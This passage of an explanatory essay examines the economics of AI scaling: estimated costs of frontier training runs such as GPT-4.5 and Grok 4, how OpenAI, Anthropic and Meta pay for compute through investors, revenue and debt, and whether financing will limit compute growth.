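Progress sped up after the change. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, the best score rose by 14 points a year between the first reasoning models and November 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Sutskever may have been right that pretraining alone was yielding less than people had hoped, but models without reasoning still improved, and the 6 points a year probably understates what pretraining contributes, since reasoning models are also built on pretrained ones.

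Results on practical work have improved even faster. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

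Forethought's figures can be used to roughly divide the progress made before reasoning models between compute and better methods. Compute grew fourfold and efficiency threefold, for a combined factor of 12. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 56% of that gain and better methods for 44%. With the slower efficiency gain from the AlexNet comparison, the share of methods drops to about a quarter. Scale therefore probably contributed more than methods, though not overwhelmingly more.

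The gains since then can't be divided this way. The 8 points a year that separate the two groups in Epoch AI's index can't simply be credited to reasoning, because reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning use a great deal of compute themselves, and training runs have kept growing. By Kaplan's formula, a year's fivefold growth in compute lowers the loss by only about 8%, which seems far too little to explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. But a 12% lower loss also seems far too little to explain how GPT-3 learned to add. The change of method very likely explains most of the acceleration since 2024, but it relied on models that only large, expensive training runs had made good enough.

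## Who paid for runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars

In 2019 a very large training run was a research expense. The systems that used the most compute played Go and StarCraft II, and nobody paid to use them. A head of research who wanted $100 million for one run would have had to take it from other projects and could have promised little in return. Pesenti managed a research budget, so it was reasonable for him to think nobody could afford such a run.

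The large companies did have the money. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural-network compute went to inference (running finished models for users), so companies could move some of those chips to training or afford to buy many more. The world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, and a $1 billion run would have been a thousandth of that. But OpenAI said training runs could keep growing for several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists". Pesenti's premise makes most sense as a prediction that no such incentive would appear.

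Google, Amazon and Microsoft could afford such runs. GPT-3 cost about $5 million in compute, so a run 100 times as large would have cost about $500 million at the same price per FLOP. In 2020 each of the three companies spent roughly $20 billion on research and development and about as much on capital expenditure (lasting assets such as chips and data centers). The larger run would have taken less than half a percent of their combined spending on both. GPT-3 also gave them a reason to pay, since one model could do many kinds of commercial work. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, notes that GPT-3 was good enough to power Copilot, GitHub's code-writing tool, and that GPT-3.5 became the basis for the first version of ChatGPT.

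Even so, companies were slow to spend the money. GPT-4, which used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, came out almost three years after it. Pesenti underestimated how much companies could pay, though for a while they spent no more than he expected.

### What the largest runs cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so most figures are outside estimates. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI gives a range for each of three inputs: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle values (geometric means) give:

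63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For xAI's Grok 4, the best starting point is Epoch AI's compute estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula to turn compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves. An H100 can do at most about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. At 35% utilization and $2 an hour per chip, training Grok 4 would cost about $800 million.

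| Run | Date | Estimated cost | Pricing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About $5 million | Estimate by Lambda, a cloud provider |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Over $100 million | Remark by Sam Altman, no method given |
| GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | About $390 million | Chips, days and rental price |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About $800 million | Compute converted at rental price |
| Costliest run in Epoch AI's database | Up to July 2026 | About $400 million | Ten times GPT-4's $40 million in hardware wear and electricity |

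The gap between the last two rows is smaller than it looks, because estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high as those based on hardware wear. Even half of the $390 million estimate for GPT-4.5 is $195 million, which removes most of the doubt GPT-4 left about whether anyone had paid at least $100 million for a run.

Nobody has publicly documented a run that cost $1 billion or more. GPT-4.5 would have passed $1 billion only if all three inputs were near the top of their ranges. If they vary independently, the chance of that is about 3%. At $2 an hour, Grok 4 would have passed $1 billion if utilization was below 28%, which is quite possible, since Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning. But xAI trains mostly on its own chips, so the rental price probably overstates what it paid. Developers have disclosed little about their largest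 models since early 2025, and one of them may well have spent $1 billion on a run without disclosing it.

Some people in the industry erred in the opposite direction from Pesenti. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025, according to Meyer. No public estimate shows that models at either price appeared on time.

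### The rest of the research bill

The final training run is a small part of what a company spends on developing models. Before it starts, researchers run many smaller experiments, generate training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of the models it released. The $5 billion figure is rough because it is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, before the year ended.

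Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimated from the documents MiniMax and Z.ai filed before selling shares in Hong Kong that final runs made up about 23% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12% of Z.ai's. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, so its final runs cost about $32 million in total. Companies that follow the leaders can skip some experiments because they already know what worked. This makes the leaders' spending riskier than its size suggests, since rivals can get some of the benefit without paying for it.

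Pesenti's premise is even further off if by "experiment" he meant a whole project. If GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's research compute matched its share of the final runs, it cost nearly $4 billion to develop, so someone has paid ten figures as well.

### Investors, customers and lenders

Investors paid first. OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024 and spent nearly $6 billion on compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, based on press reports of an audited statement that OpenAI had not filed publicly. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors, so some of the money investors put in came back to Microsoft as sales.

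Customers now pay much of the bill, at least at Anthropic. The company spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its revenue grew even faster for a time. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that its revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to just over two dollars in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also raised $65 billion from investors in May. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it had raised $141 billion in all and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had spent little of that money.

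OpenAI was in a weaker position, because its customers were probably not yet covering its compute bill. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure. Its revenue had reached an annual rate of just over $40 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*.

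These sums pay for much more than training. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. If it split $50 billion the same way in 2026 and again put a tenth of the research half into final runs, those runs would cost $2.5 billion in total. Such a budget could easily include a billion-dollar run. OpenAI described a similar situation in 2018, in which companies need enormous numbers of chips to serve customers and a very large training run is a modest addition.

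### How Anthropic borrowed $34.5 billion for chips

The last source of funding was debt, which lets a company use hardware it could not buy outright. When Anthropic announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American data centers, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, most of it for more than a gigawatt's worth of TPUs, Google's AI chips.

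A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money for the chips, buys them in racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's payments to cover the interest and repay the debt. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion, which they pay out in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They hold three classes of debt:

| Class | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
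|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more TPUs are sold, doesn't lend any of this money. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the senior lenders first, and Broadcom covers what those lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

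Cottier and colleagues assume that chips keep about 72% of their price after a year. At that rate, if Anthropic defaulted after a year having repaid nothing, the racks would sell for about $25 billion. The senior lenders would be $5 billion short, which Broadcom would pay them, and the junior lenders would lose all $4.5 billion. This explains why the junior lenders want 8.5%, though the gap of 2.75 points between A2 and B reflects both their being repaid after the senior lenders and their lack of a guarantee.

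Anthropic's data centers use a similar arrangement. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them at five sites, and the cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the computing capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest at the Lake Mariner site, so they evidently still see real risks.

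Pesenti was picturing a company paying out of its own budget when he said that nobody could afford a run. Anthropic instead got investment funds to pay for the chips up front, in return for five years of lease payments that it expects its customers to cover. The junior debt is the best evidence that lenders trust those payments, because nobody guarantees it. But it is only 13% of the total, and without Broadcom the rest would have cost more and perhaps been harder to raise.

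### Meta after Pesenti

Meta, Pesenti's former employer, paid for its expansion mainly with money from its own business. The cluster he called "staggeringly expensive" in 2022 was small compared with what followed. By the end of 2025, Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). It had also begun to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

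24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, Meta planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on capital expenditure that year. A $1 billion training run, which Pesenti had thought nobody could afford, would take less than 1% of that budget.

Most of this money does not go into training runs. According to outside estimates, Meta used about half of its AI compute in mid-2025 for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems increase the advertising revenue that pays for the chips. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to buy AI hardware on a huge scale even before its language models earned much.

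But Meta's own income may not be enough for much longer. The Financial Times reported in June that the company was considering selling billions of dollars' worth of shares to help fund its 2026 spending, and Meta's shares fell by 5% to 7%.

### The cost argument at today's scale

The current version of Pesenti's argument is about the whole economy rather than one company's research budget. Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute and governance, warned in 2023 that the hardware for a single leading model could in theory cost more than the yearly output of the United States by around the mid-2030s. He said "the capabilities need to be quite good" for anyone to spend even 1% of that output on one run (Meyer quotes both remarks).

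Josh You makes a more detailed case that compute cannot keep growing at its present rate. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The leading developers can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. In Josh You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

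After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. You calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year, even with better chips. This spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. You thinks this is feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth.

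Yet You does not expect progress to hit a "wall" if this growth slows. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models with a fixed amount of compute. Pesenti had said much the same in July 2019. You's argument is stronger than Pesenti's claim about nine-figure runs because it depends on the size of the world economy, which changes much more slowly than a company's willingness to spend.

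A shortage of cash could slow spending earlier. Epoch AI compared capital expenditure with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. From 2023 to early 2026, their combined capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and their cash flow about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had reached that point by June, while Meta would reach it around the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft a year later. Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the crossover for large AI spenders slightly earlier, in the second quarter of 2026.

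The companies remain very profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data center over the years it is in use, but the companies have to pay for it now. Amazon's cash flow after capital expenditure fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026), and in June Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of shares in one of the largest offerings ever. If both trends continued for two years after the crossover, outside money would have to cover nearly half of the five companies' capital expenditure.

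Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was nonetheless unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Its main evidence is Anthropic's borrowing, much of which investors arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. Rental prices for AI chips also support this conclusion. They rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that buyers had money and chips were scarce. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under its long-term ones.

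The August conclusion covers only the near term and depends on guarantors whose finances are tightening. Google backs the rent on Anthropic's data centers, but if Epoch AI's trends continue, Alphabet's capital expenditure will exceed its cash flow around the start of 2027. In the autumn, lenders also became more exposed to a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, after rising 144% in the previous quarter. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that monthly revenue barely grew between July and September, and notes that rising interest rates were making debt more expensive for cloud companies that had borrowed tens of billions of dollars.

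Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts could not be cancelled, so the company would owe about $441 billion even if its customers stopped buying.
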